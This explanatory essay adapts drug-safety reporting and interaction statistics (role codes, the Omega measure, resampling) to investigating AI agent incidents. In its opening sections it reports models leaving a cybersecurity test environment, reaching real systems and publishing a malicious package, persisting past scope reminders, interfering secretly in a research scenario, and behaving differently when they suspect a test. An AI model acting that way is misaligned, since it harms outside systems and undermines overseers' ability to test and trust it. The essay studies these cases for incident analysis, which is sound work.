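To judge a base model, a reporter needs this kind of evidence about what comparable models do under the same instructions. Here it would make Gemini 3.1 Pro suspect. But 20 runs leave wide margins. For 11 out of 20, the 95% interval is about 34% to 74%, and a model that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario by trying it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody searched for the version that would provoke it.

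### Restarting a real incident halfway

Researchers can also rerun real events. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

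Anthropic didn't repeat these long runs from the beginning. It cut the record of each run at a chosen point, edited one thing in it, and let the model continue from there many times. Anthropic calls this resampling. For example, to find out whether Mythos 5 carried on mainly because it had already started, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action:

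| Turns between reminder and action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder's effect halved within two or three turns of the model's own activity, though its wording stayed the same. A report that recorded only that the instruction was present would leave this out. Drug reports have a field for the time between the last dose and the reaction, and an AI report could have a similar one for the number of steps between an instruction and the behavior.

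Anthropic also tested Mythos 5's explanation for its actions, that the internet it had reached was simulated. At one point in the record, adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged they might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, with or without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs. The model's stated belief therefore seems to have had little effect on its actions. An analyst who read only its written reasoning would probably have blamed the misleading prompt.

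An investigator should also rerun the unchanged system from the unedited record before altering anything, because a single event can make a system look more or less careful than it usually is. In one of the other incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most reruns from the same point in the record, it continued the attack.

Resampling is weaker when the component being tested acted early. Everything before the cut stays in the record, so the model may misbehave partly because it is continuing from that record. If the shop cut the record of its leak just before the email went out and swapped in the parent model, the email would already contain the order history that the fine-tuned model put there. To test fine-tuning, the shop has to start again from the customer's first message.

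Anthropic therefore also built a full simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and ran different models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Language models graded most of these results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient in one condition will usually be so in the other.

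### Reading the log without rerunning

Because reruns cost money, developers would like a model to identify the cause of a failure from its log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests whether models can do this for systems in which several agents work together, such as one that browses the web and another that reads files. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failures from 127 such systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of 184 failures. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments.

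A mistake is decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, and letting the task continue from there, would make the task succeed. In practice, the experts judged this by reading rather than by rerunning the task.

The best automated method for identifying the agent named the right one in 53.5% of cases, and a different method was best at finding the step, with 14.2% right. Giving a model the whole log at once worked better for identifying the agent, while going through it step by step usually worked better for locating the mistake. In short logs, the whole-log method found the right step in about 13% of cases, compared with 19% for choosing at random. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better than GPT-4o. Current models may well be, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still relies on these figures, and adds that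 a complete log may be compatible with several explanations.

The definition also handles interactions poorly. When several mistakes are decisive, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest, whereas role codes can be assigned to more than one. In the shop's leak, the agent put the full order history into an email and then sent it to the sister. Correcting either step would have prevented the leak, so the rule selects the earlier one, writing the email. If the agent had entered the address first and written the email afterwards, the rule would select entering the address, even though the components were the same.

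### What a rerun can't bring back

An investigator can rerun only a version that somebody has kept. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so outsiders can't test it against the previous version. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers set up secure programmes in which investigators of severe incidents can use the model version and environment involved in the incident, if necessary on the developer's premises. For this to work, the developer would have to keep the old weights and the shop would have to keep its old scaffold and prompts.

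The log may also lack something the model saw, such as the summaries some agents write of their earlier work when a conversation gets too long. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 record at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of yes answers was near zero between the first summary and the second, and then jumped to about 40%. An investigator who had the full conversation but not the summaries would restart the agent with different input from what it originally had.

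Testers usually replace outside services with simulations, because the real services change or shut down and a rerun shouldn't send real emails. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the output of every tool, and Anthropic had a Claude model do the same in some of its resampling. A simulation contains only the faults that somebody thought to include. If the shop's real order database lists the sofa twice and the simulated one doesn't, the agent will promise the right refund in every rerun, and the reruns won't show that the database caused the error.

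A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the research scenario might be a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to mean much. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate of harmful actions may overstate how often they would harm a real company, or it may show that they would also wrongly conclude that a real environment is simulated.

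If the agent's suspicion that it is being tested changed all four rates by the same amount, the interaction contrast would stay the same. But if suspicion affects only some of the sets, it can produce a contrast unrelated to the components. Suppose the shop's copy of the new email tool is an obvious fake and its copy of the old one isn't. The agent may then be more careful, or more careless, only in the two sets with the new tool, and the effect may be larger when the prompt draws its attention to emails.

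A tester can swap a base model's weights but can't remove them. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore name the model used for comparison, as the codebook does in its entry for a base model.

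## Finding interactions across many reports

A rerun can test a combination of components only after somebody has suspected it, but with enough drug reports, an analyst can find a combination that no reporter suspected. Suppose a doctor codes simvastatin as suspect and clarithromycin as concomitant. Her report looks like an ordinary case of muscle damage from simvastatin. But an analyst who counts many reports may find that muscle damage is much more common in those that list both drugs than in those that list only one. Drug safety staff call such a pattern a signal. It gives experts a reason to look more closely, though the drugs may turn out not to have interacted.

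The analyst can't count only the drugs coded as interacting, because reporters often code two interacting drugs as separate suspects or blame only one of them. Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007), in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*, therefore count every report that lists both drugs, whatever their roles. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes*, which concerns a dangerous heart rhythm, also included suspect, interacting and concomitant drugs in the American data. Some researchers use suspect drugs only, which would discard nearly half of the drug entries in the American file from 2017.

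### Four groups of reports

The analyst chooses two drugs and one event and sorts the whole database into four groups. The numbers here are invented:

| Drugs listed | Reports | Reports of the event | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Drug 1 only | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Drug 2 only | 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% |
| Both | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

In an interaction analysis, each report belongs to exactly one group. In *The toxicity profile and temporal dynamics of dual PD-1/CTLA-4 immune checkpoint blockade*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied nivolumab and ipilimumab, two cancer drugs that doctors often give together. For one measure, they counted all reports with nivolumab as the primary suspect, including those that also listed ipilimumab. For the interaction measure, they had to separate reports of nivolumab alone from reports of the combination, because otherwise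 the figure for nivolumab alone would already contain part of any interaction.

The 0.5% means that one in 200 reports about drug 1 mentions the event. The shares are not risks, because they leave out people who took a drug without anyone sending a report, and nobody knows how many such people there are.

The group of reports with both drugs is usually the smallest, so the size of the database matters. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, because few patients take gemcitabine, a chemotherapy drug, with an anticoagulant such as warfarin, and any single country would have too few reports. VigiBase holds tens of millions of reports from more than 130 countries.

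### What to expect if the drugs don't interact

The 2.5% share is higher than for either drug alone, but two drugs that each cause an event will cause more of it together even if they don't interact. The analyst needs to know how much of an increase to expect without an interaction.

Norén and colleagues start with the patients. Let *a* be the background risk of the event, *b* the extra risk from drug 1 and *c* the extra risk from drug 2. If these act independently, a patient on both drugs escapes the event only by escaping all three, so the risk is

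1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) ≈ a + b + c

The approximation works because the risks are small, which makes their products tiny. This is the additive baseline from the furniture shop's test runs.

A drug database doesn't record how many patients took each drug, so Norén and colleagues use the reports of all other events as a substitute. Let *d* be the risk of some other event that leads to a report, and assume that it is the same in all four groups. The share of drug 1 reports that mention the event is then (a + b) ÷ (a + b + d). These shares don't add up exactly, because the event is in both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The odds do add up. The odds are the share divided by one minus the share, which here gives (a + b) ÷ d. So if the drugs don't interact:

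odds with both = odds with drug 1 only + odds with drug 2 only − odds with neither

As in the shop's runs, subtracting the last term avoids counting the background twice. In the example, the odds combine to 0.005025 + 0.003009 − 0.001001 = 0.007033. Dividing by 1.007033 converts them to a share of 0.698%, or about 2.79 of 400 reports. Doing the same calculation on the shares gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7%, or 2.8 reports, which is almost the same because the event is rare.

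If the event is less common with a drug than without it, Norén and colleagues use the background rate for that drug. Otherwise a chance dip in that drug's rate would lower the expected number of reports and make the combination look worse than it is.

The assumption about *d* can fail if the two drugs also interact to cause other reactions. Reports of those reactions enlarge the group with both drugs, so the event under study makes up a smaller share of that group. The analyst can reduce the problem by comparing the event only with reactions that neither drug affects, but a clinical expert has to choose those reactions, which isn't practical when a computer is checking every pair.

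### Omega

Observing 10 reports where 2.8 were expected looks convincing, but one report where 0.01 was expected is a hundred times too many and could easily be chance. Norén and colleagues therefore add half a report to both numbers. Their measure, Omega, is a logarithm to base 2:

Ω = log₂ [(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

An Omega of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 about four times as many. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts lowers the ratio from 100 to about 3 when there is one report and 0.01 expected. Norén and colleagues chose 0.5 after trials on the WHO database because it was just enough to stop the method from highlighting combinations with fewer than three reports.

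In the example, Omega is log₂ (10.5 ÷ 3.29), or about 1.67. To allow for chance, the analyst also calculates the lower end of a 95% interval. The usual formula is

lower limit = Ω − 1.96 ÷ (ln 2 × √observed)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With ten reports, the subtraction is 1.96 ÷ (0.693 × 3.162), or 0.89, so the lower limit is about 0.78. A lower limit above zero counts as a signal, so this pair is one. Seven reports would have been just enough, and six would not.

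Norén and colleagues call that formula crude. Their more exact method, which uses a probability distribution for the true ratio, gives a lower limit of 0.64 in the example and would need eight reports. The difference matters most with very few reports. With two reports and almost none expected, the crude formula gives a lower limit of about 0.3, a signal, while the exact method gives about −0.3. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) presents both methods. Readers of a study that reports a positive lower limit for a pair should check which method it used and how many reports it had.

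Omega depends on reporters listing drugs they don't suspect. Suppose that in 70% of the reports that should list both drugs, the reporter left out drug 2 because it seemed irrelevant. The group with both drugs shrinks to 120 reports, 3 of which include the event. The other 280 reports, 7 of which include the event, move to the group for drug 1 only. Omega is then 1.32 and its lower limit is −0.31, so the signal disappears although the patients are the same. The omission also makes drug 1 look slightly more dangerous on its own. If reporters list drug 2 but give it the wrong role code, the four groups don't change.

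### Other baselines

The result also depends on the choice of an additive baseline. In the invented example, drug 1 makes the event five times as common and drug 2 makes it three times as common. If independent effects multiply, patients on both drugs should have fifteen times the background share, or 1.5%. A third option is to expect only the higher of the two single-drug shares. The table applies Omega's formulas to each baseline.

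| Baseline | Expected share | Expected reports | Lower limit | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher of the two drugs | 0.5% | 2.0 | 1.18 | Yes |
| Additive | 0.7% | 2.8 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Multiplicative | 1.5% | 6.0 | −0.20 | No |

The first baseline is too low because two drugs that simply add their effects would exceed it. With enough reports, it would flag every pair of drugs with the same side effect as an interaction.

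Choosing between the other two baselines, additive and multiplicative, is harder. Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger tried both in *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database* (2007), using four known interactions in the American data, including one between methotrexate and the painkiller diclofenac. Multiplicative models are convenient because standard software for logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. Norén and colleagues prefer the additive baseline, following the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and his co-authors, who argued in 1980 that absolute differences in risk matter more to patients and public health than relative ones. If two drugs together harm more people than their separate effects would, keeping them apart can prevent the extra harm.

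Their best evidence is a case where the multiplicative baseline fails badly. Gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats, was already contraindicated with cerivastatin, a drug from the same family as simvastatin, when cerivastatin went on sale. The WHO database still held 1,431 reports that listed both drugs, and 76% of them mentioned rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle. The share was 0.1% of reports with neither drug, 4% with only gemfibrozil and 25% with only cerivastatin.

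The additive baseline for rhabdomyolysis with cerivastatin and gemfibrozil together is 27%, so the observed 76% is a clear signal, with a lower limit of 1.38. In logistic regression the odds multiply, which gives an expected share of about 94%, so the same 76% appears as a negative interaction. This happens because the background share is so low that cerivastatin raised it roughly 250-fold and gemfibrozil 40-fold, and no real combination can match the product of those increases. The regression also found no interaction between clarithromycin and digoxin, a heart drug, although a raised drug level appeared in 41% of the reports that listed both, against an additive baseline of 12%.

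A multiplicative baseline is still valid if the question is whether one drug changes the other's relative effect. But a drug safety analyst is usually looking for avoidable harm, and using this baseline would miss one of the best-known dangerous combinations.

### Comparing the methods

Nobody has a complete list of which drugs really interact, so Jung and Jung (2024), in *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, simulated data in which they knew whether two drugs interacted. Each simulated database had 10 million reports with neither drug, 100,000 with each drug alone and 10,000 with both. They set the true share of reports with the event in each group, drew the number of events at random, and repeated this 3,000 times for each of 48 settings. Half of the settings had an interaction, and half had none by either the additive or the multiplicative definition.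 They then counted how often each of six methods produced a signal.

The table shows four of the methods for finding interactions across many reports. The chi-square method compares the observed and expected numbers of reports. It uses the same additive baseline as Omega but corrects differently for small numbers.

| Method | False signals when effects add | False signals when effects multiply | Interactions found, about 1.5 reports | About 6 to 9 reports | About 51 to 81 reports |
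|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | 0–6% | 0–19% | 7–10% | 21–58% | 94–100% |
| Chi-square | 0–7% | 0–17% | 11–21% | 19–58% | 92–100% |
| Additive regression | 0–3% | 0–9% | Under 1% | 9–49% | 94–100% |
| Multiplicative regression | 0–7% | 0–6% | 0–4% | 3–77% | 3–100% |

Jung and Jung conclude that Omega and the chi-square method did best in most settings, and that analysts should use several methods together. The number of reports matters more than the choice between these two. Both detect at most about a fifth of the interactions with one or two reports, and nearly all of them with fifty. *Utilization of chi-square statistics for screening adverse drug-drug interactions* (Gosho and colleagues, 2017), which proposed the chi-square method, had also found it somewhat more sensitive than Omega with two or fewer reports (9–29% against 3–24%).

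The two worst figures in the table result from differing definitions of interaction. Omega's 19% comes from a setting where the true shares were 0.01875% with neither drug, 0.03% and 0.05% with one, and 0.08% with both. There is no interaction by the multiplicative definition, but there is one by the additive definition Omega uses, because 0.08% exceeds the additive baseline of 0.061%. Multiplicative regression found 3% of the interactions in a setting with about 81 reports because the true shares were 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, and 0.8% is exactly what the multiplicative definition predicts when there is no interaction.

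Jung and Jung also added one event to every simulated count for the combination, so that the count was never zero. When the true average is half an event, the extra event triples the average. The results for the rarest events therefore probably don't transfer well to real reports.

They also tried the methods on about 1.1 million Korean reports. Domperidone, for nausea, and amiodarone, for irregular heartbeat, can together cause a dangerous change in the heart's electrical activity. Only 18 reports listed both drugs, but 4 of them mentioned this change, compared with an additive baseline of about 0.3. Five of the six methods, all but multiplicative regression, detected the interaction. Potassium chloride and spironolactone, a drug that makes the body retain potassium, can together cause too much potassium in the blood. All the methods that use an additive or multiplicative baseline missed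 this known interaction. Twelve reports with both drugs mentioned high potassium, but the additive baseline was about 24, because a very high share of the reports for spironolactone alone already mentioned it. Doctors who know about an interaction may also avoid the combination or monitor patients closely, so the best-known interactions can be hard to find in the reports.

*Subset Analysis for Screening Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Using Pharmacovigilance Database* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2020) examined 3,924 pairs of suspect drugs reported with Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, in Japanese data. Omega, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses for interaction analysis according to the paper, highlighted 712 pairs, fewer than either of two simpler methods. About 76% of Omega's pairs were in the study's reference list, compared with 60% and 30% for the simpler methods.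 That list consisted of pairs on which three other statistical methods agreed, so the study shows that Omega mostly highlights pairs that similar methods also highlight. It does not show whether those pairs interact in patients.

### Requiring four methods to agree

In *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors*, Fan, Sun and Li (2026) followed the advice to use several methods. They studied aromatase inhibitors and CDK4/6 inhibitors, two classes of breast cancer drug that doctors prescribe together. They counted an event as an interaction signal only if it passed four tests: Omega, the chi-square method, the additive model and the multiplicative model. They found 28,495 reports in the FDA's database that listed a drug from each class, and 51 events passed all four tests. The most common was neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, with 3,205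 reports.

Requiring four methods to agree reduces the number of signals that depend on one formula or baseline. It doesn't protect against a problem in the reports themselves, because all four methods use the same four groups of reports. Here the groups differed in who wrote the reports. Consumers sent 52% of the reports that listed only a CDK4/6 inhibitor and 38% of those that listed both drugs, while physicians sent 15% and 29%. Neutropenia takes a blood test to find, so it may appear more often in the combination reports partly because doctors wrote a larger share of them. Neutropenia remained a signal for the combination when Fan and colleagues kept only reports from health professionals, but that check used ordinary measures of over-reporting, not the four interaction models.

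Some reports that listed only a CDK4/6 inhibitor probably came from patients who were also taking an aromatase inhibitor but didn't mention it. Many reports also lacked treatment dates, so Fan and colleagues couldn't confirm that patients who took both drugs took them at the same time.

### What a database-wide search finds

Norén and colleagues searched for every combination of two drugs and one event in the WHO database, which held about 3.2 million reports at the end of 2004. They found 14,927 combinations with a lower limit above zero. No team of experts could investigate that many properly, and the strongest signals were often not interactions.

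Ten of the top twenty drug pairs came from a single series of 25 reports of strabismus (a squint). All 25 reports listed the same five drugs, which make ten pairs. The reports looked like duplicates, but their similarity fell just short of the threshold for removing them.

Another signal linked celecoxib, a painkiller, and citalopram, an antidepressant, with "drug abuse". The original reports showed that pharmacists had confused the brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, and given patients the wrong drug. Like the report about hydroxyzine and hydralazine, these reports named both drugs although each patient had taken only one. Norén and colleagues were glad to have found the confusion, which is also worth preventing.

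Three more of the strongest signals involved cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, with events such as heart block and depression. They came from about 600 very similar reports that a law firm had sent to a drug company. The reports described different patients, so they were not duplicates, but the firm's choice of cases and wording could affect all of them. The formula for the lower limit treats each report as independent evidence.

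A person has to read the reports behind a signal. Hult and colleagues (2020), at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, combined statistical detection with filters to select the drug pairs that deserved attention, and published three interaction signals. Other researchers are less careful. According to the notes for the Centre's podcast, *Drug Safety Matters*, the number of studies based on databases of these reports has risen sharply, and some journals have decided to stop accepting them.

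### The same groups for AI systems

AI reports could be sorted into the same four groups if each report listed every active component, not only the suspects. If customers of many shops complained about an agent, an analyst could compare the number of complaints about privacy leaks with the number of all other complaints for shops with only a new model, only a new email tool, both or neither. Public collections built from news stories lack the detail needed for this.

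A company that runs agents for many shops could do better, because it can count every conversation, including those that went well. Here is an invented example:

| Configuration | Conversations | Leaks | Leaks per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old tool | 3,000,000 | 300 | 1 |
| New model, old tool | 100,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Old model, new tool | 50,000 | 15 | 3 |
| New model, new tool | 20,000 | 24 | 12 |

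The additive baseline for the last row is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 per 10,000, or 8 leaks. The company observed 24, so Omega is 1.53 and its lower limit is 0.95. Because the company knows how many conversations each row covers, it can also say that the combination caused about 8 extra leaks in every 10,000 conversations. The ten drug reports in the earlier example might have come from a thousand patients or a million, and the number of patients can't be calculated from the reports.

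Even with true denominators, a company that counts leaks from complaints can see an interaction that doesn't exist. Suppose the real rates are 2 leaks per 10,000 conversations with neither change, 6 with the new model, 4 with the new tool and 8 with both, which is exactly additive. Customers report half the leaks from the old tool but all of those from the new one, perhaps because the new tool shows them a copy of each email. The company then records 1, 3, 4 and 8. The additive baseline is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, so the 8 recorded with both changes looks like an interaction.

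The drug method would have avoided this mistake if customers of the new tool were also twice as likely to complain about everything else, because comparing leaks with other complaints cancels a general tendency to complain. Norén and colleagues make this point about reporting habits that affect one drug as a whole. A company that divides by conversations should instead detect leaks the same way everywhere, for example with software that checks every outgoing email for order histories. Even if the software misses half the leaks, Omega barely changes as long as it misses the same proportion in every group.

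The counts don't have to include anybody's messages. A daily total of conversations and leaks for each combination of versions would still be available after the logs are deleted at 30 days. But, as with incident reports, the developer and the shop may each hold only part of the information. If the shop runs an openly available model on its own computers, the developer has no count.

Versions also change much faster than medicines do. If the model changes every six weeks and the tool every month, a particular pair exists for a month at most. A shop with 50,000 conversations in that month and one leak per 25,000 would see two leaks, too few for the exact form of Omega. The company could group versions by a property that matters, such as whether the tool can write to any address. Fan and colleagues similarly treated seven drugs as two classes. But grouping can hide a fault in one version by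 averaging it with the others. In their study, changes in the heart's electrical activity passed all four tests for the combined classes, although the evidence they cite for a mechanism concerns one drug, ribociclib.

The small number of base models causes a different problem. In a drug database, most patients take neither of the two drugs being compared, so the comparison group is huge. Many AI products share a few base models, and if a developer retires an old version, all of its customers may move to the new one within weeks. If no shop ever connects the new tool to the old model, that row of the table stays empty and the additive baseline can't be calculated. The way shops choose models can also bias the comparison. If those with the most sensitive data prefer one model, that model will have more serious leaks even if it behaves no worse than the others, just as a drug for very ill patients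 appears in many reports of death.

Dependent reports may distort the AI figures most, because software can repeat one fault thousands of times in a night. Suppose 200 shops use the new model with the new tool, and one shop's agent sends 1,000 wrong emails. If the company expected 5 wrong emails across all 200 shops, Omega is 7.5 and its lower limit is 7.4, far higher than for cerivastatin and gemfibrozil with rhabdomyolysis. If the company instead counts shops that sent wrong emails, there is only one. If it expected 0.4 such shops, Omega is 0.74 and its lower limit is −2.1, which is not a signal.

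Counting shops is safer when the cause might be specific to one of them, such as a mistake in its own scaffold. But the company then needs leaks at several shops before it has a signal, and a real interaction could do harm in the meantime. Instead of waiting, it can rerun the one shop's agent with the old tool and then with the old model, and use the counts to find which other shops have the same pair of tool and model.

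## Who assigns the roles, and how often they err

Omega counts every drug on a report, whatever its role code, but many other analyses count only suspect drugs. Those analyses depend on the role field, which usually records the opinion of the person who described the case. That person may be a specialist or a patient who is guessing.

Nobody can say how often the codes are wrong, because that would require knowing the correct code for every report. Researchers have studied the question indirectly by rereading reports, comparing two countries, and running the same analysis with and without the concomitant drugs.

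### Adding a suspicion and removing one

Suppose the man on warfarin phones the company that makes his clarithromycin and blames the antibiotic for his nosebleed. The company's staff think the infection was responsible and would prefer to code clarithromycin as concomitant, but they can't, because the role field records the reporter's view. The company can still record its disagreement in the grid that links drugs to reactions, under its own name and next to the patient's opinion. According to the European Medicines Agency, some regulators require the company to give an opinion.

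The company can, however, add a suspicion. In a case from a study or a patient support programme, a suspicion from either the company or the reporter, such as a study doctor, is enough for a report, even if the other disagrees.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012), a draft that the agency later replaced, treats every unprompted report as a suspicion that the drug caused the event, unless the reporter states that the two were unrelated.

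Together, these rules let a company add suspicion but not remove the reporter's. This makes sense because an unfounded suspicion takes up some of a reviewer's time, while a deleted one may hide a danger that nobody else has noticed. Similarly, if a company can't tell whether a reaction is already covered by the product's official information, it must treat the reaction as unexpected. If the reaction is also serious, the company has 15 days to report it.

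The rules are less helpful when two reporters disagree. Each drug has only one role code, so if a patient blames the antibiotic and his doctor blames the warfarin, the disagreement has to be recorded in the grid or the written account. The 2012 draft is similarly coarse about medical confirmation, counting a whole report as medically confirmed if a doctor confirms one of several reactions the patient reported.

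They also don't help when the reporter overlooks an interaction. A company pharmacologist who recognises it can only describe it in the comments, where a search by role code won't find it.

### What a second reading found in Germany

Dubrall and colleagues (2026) narrowed down the 9,276 German reports on psychiatric drugs before reading any. Nearly half listed only one drug. In 1,811 reports (19.5%), a reference database flagged at least one pair of psychiatric drugs that could interact. The researchers kept only pairs that appeared in more than ten reports, which left 1,342 reports. Of these, they identified 206 (15%) with at least a possible interaction.

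The share varied widely with the type of harm. The researchers found an interaction in 20 (4.1%) of the 486 reports that the database had flagged for a risk of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. They found an interaction in 29% of the reports flagged for toxic effects on the nerves and heart, which mostly concerned lithium with an antipsychotic. An analyst therefore can't correct a count of suspicious pairs by multiplying it by 15%.

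The article doesn't give the role codes of the interacting drugs in the 206 reports. Every report had at least one psychiatric drug coded as suspect or interacting, but that could have been a third drug not involved in the interaction. The 206 reports therefore don't show how many interactions the original reporters had recognised.

The companion study of psychiatric and other medicines, by Dubrall and colleagues, does give codes for a smaller group. It covers bleeding in patients who took an SSRI antidepressant with another drug that makes bleeding more likely:

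| SSRI taken with | Reports of bleeding | Both drugs suspected | Interaction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet inhibitors, such as aspirin | 45 | 42 | 8 |
| Anticoagulants | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Painkillers such as ibuprofen | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 63 | 13 |

Reporters suspected both drugs in 94% of these cases but reported an interaction in only 19%. A few reports may appear in more than one row. Reporters suspected both drugs in only 30 of 211 reports in which the patient took such a pair and didn't bleed, so they weren't just suspecting everything. The article doesn't specify whether "interaction reported" refers to the role code, the reaction term or a remark in the text. In any case, an analyst who searched only for explicit interactions would have missed about four in five of these cases.

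The 94% probably overstates how well reporters assign roles. If a doctor blamed a bleed entirely on aspirin and coded the SSRI as concomitant, the report would normally have been left out of the 9,276, because none of its psychiatric drugs would have been suspect. In addition, physicians and pharmacists, who know the bleeding risk well, wrote 61 of the 67 reports.

The reaction term "drug interaction" was no more reliable. It appeared in 109 (8.6%) of the 1,271 reports in which a psychiatric drug and another medicine could interact. It also appeared in 4.9% of the 2,022 reports that listed several drugs but no known interacting pair. Some of those reporters may have been mistaken, and others may have noticed an interaction with food or alcohol, or one missing from the reference database.

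### Switzerland and Austria

If reporters often miss interactions, specialists might catch more of them. *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria* (Rainer, Martinez De la Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares these neighbouring countries, which have about nine million people each. Clinical pharmacology units assess the reports in Switzerland, while Austria leaves this to a federal office that is not required to involve clinical pharmacologists.

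The researchers searched the World Health Organization's database for reports from 2008 to April 2024 that listed an interaction among the reactions. They found 1,159 from Switzerland and 340 from Austria, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Most of the difference came from physicians, who sent about 780 Swiss reports and 213 Austrian ones, while consumers sent similar numbers, 63 in Switzerland and 73 in Austria. The article's yearly averages, 87.1 and 29.8, give a ratio nearer 3 to 1, probably because they include reports without the patient's age, which the main count excludes.

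The Swiss reports also more often named a measurable effect, such as a change in the heart's electrical activity or a raised drug level, which already partly explains the interaction. The Austrian reports more often named symptoms such as delirium or dizziness.

Rainer and colleagues suggest that specialists may explain the difference, but their design can't show this. The data don't record whether a specialist handled each report, so the researchers couldn't compare reports that specialists handled with those they didn't. Two countries differ in many other ways, including how easy it is to report and how willing doctors are to do so. The article also doesn't give the total number of reports from each country. If Swiss doctors report more of everything, they will report more interactions too.

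The timing doesn't fit a simple explanation either. A constant arrangement for assessing reports can't explain why Swiss reports varied between 7 and 199 a year. Austria abolished its specialist qualification in clinical pharmacology in 2015, but Swiss reports had already overtaken Austrian ones in 2011, and Austrian numbers were fairly stable from then on.

The study also doesn't measure how accurate the reports were. Rainer and colleagues did not assess causes, so some of the additional Swiss interactions may be wrong. They regard some Austrian combinations as pharmacologically odd, such as stomach bleeding with pantoprazole, which protects the stomach. But they counted drugs and reactions that appeared in the same report, and a patient with stomach trouble is likely to be taking pantoprazole. The reporter may have correctly listed it as concomitant.

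### Counting only the suspects

Zeiss, Connemann and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants*, tested what happens when an analyst leaves out concomitant drugs. Other kinds of study had linked some antidepressants with bleeding, but earlier searches of report databases had not. Zeiss and colleagues thought doctors might be blaming better-known causes of bleeding, such as painkillers, and coding the antidepressant as concomitant.

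They used the reporting odds ratio, a common measure of whether an event is unusually frequent in reports that list a drug:

reporting odds ratio = (reports of the event with the drug ÷ other reports with the drug) ÷ (reports of the event without the drug ÷ other reports without the drug)

A value of 1 means the event is as common with the drug as without it. Zeiss and colleagues counted a signal when the whole 95% interval was above 1.

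Which role codes an analyst counts can reverse the apparent link between a drug and a reaction. Suppose bleeding appears in 5% of all reports. An antidepressant is suspect in 10,000 reports, of which 300 mention bleeding, and concomitant in another 10,000, of which 900 do. If the analyst counts only the suspect reports, the ratio of the drug's bleeding rate to the usual rate is about 0.6, and the drug seems to be linked with less bleeding than usual. If the analyst counts all 20,000, the ratio is about 1.2.

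The real data, about 18.7 million reports, showed the same pattern. The table gives how many of the 25 antidepressants produced a signal.

| Event | Suspect or interacting only | Any role | Any role, without reports that list a drug against clotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bleeding | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Stomach or bowel bleeding | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Bleeding in the upper digestive tract | 2 | 8 | 7 |

For citalopram and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, the ratio rose from 1.61 to 2.51 when concomitant reports were included.

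Including concomitant drugs finds more signals, but some may be false. Reports in which an antidepressant is concomitant are mostly complaints about another drug, and patients taking that other drug may be older or more likely to bleed. As a partial check, Zeiss and colleagues removed every report that listed an anti-clotting drug, including aspirin, and most of the signals remained (last column of the table). But they kept reports that listed ibuprofen or similar painkillers, which also cause stomach bleeding, and they didn't adjust for age.

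The pattern across drugs also doesn't quite fit the usual explanation for the bleeding, which is that antidepressants stop platelets from taking up serotonin. Mirtazapine has very little of this effect, yet it had the highest ratio for the upper digestive tract, 3.05, compared with 1.36 for paroxetine, a strong inhibitor of serotonin uptake. This may be because doctors prescribe mirtazapine to frailer patients, but a study of 430,455 people on warfarin, which Zeiss and colleagues cite, also found more stomach and bowel bleeding with mirtazapine, so its signal may be partly real.

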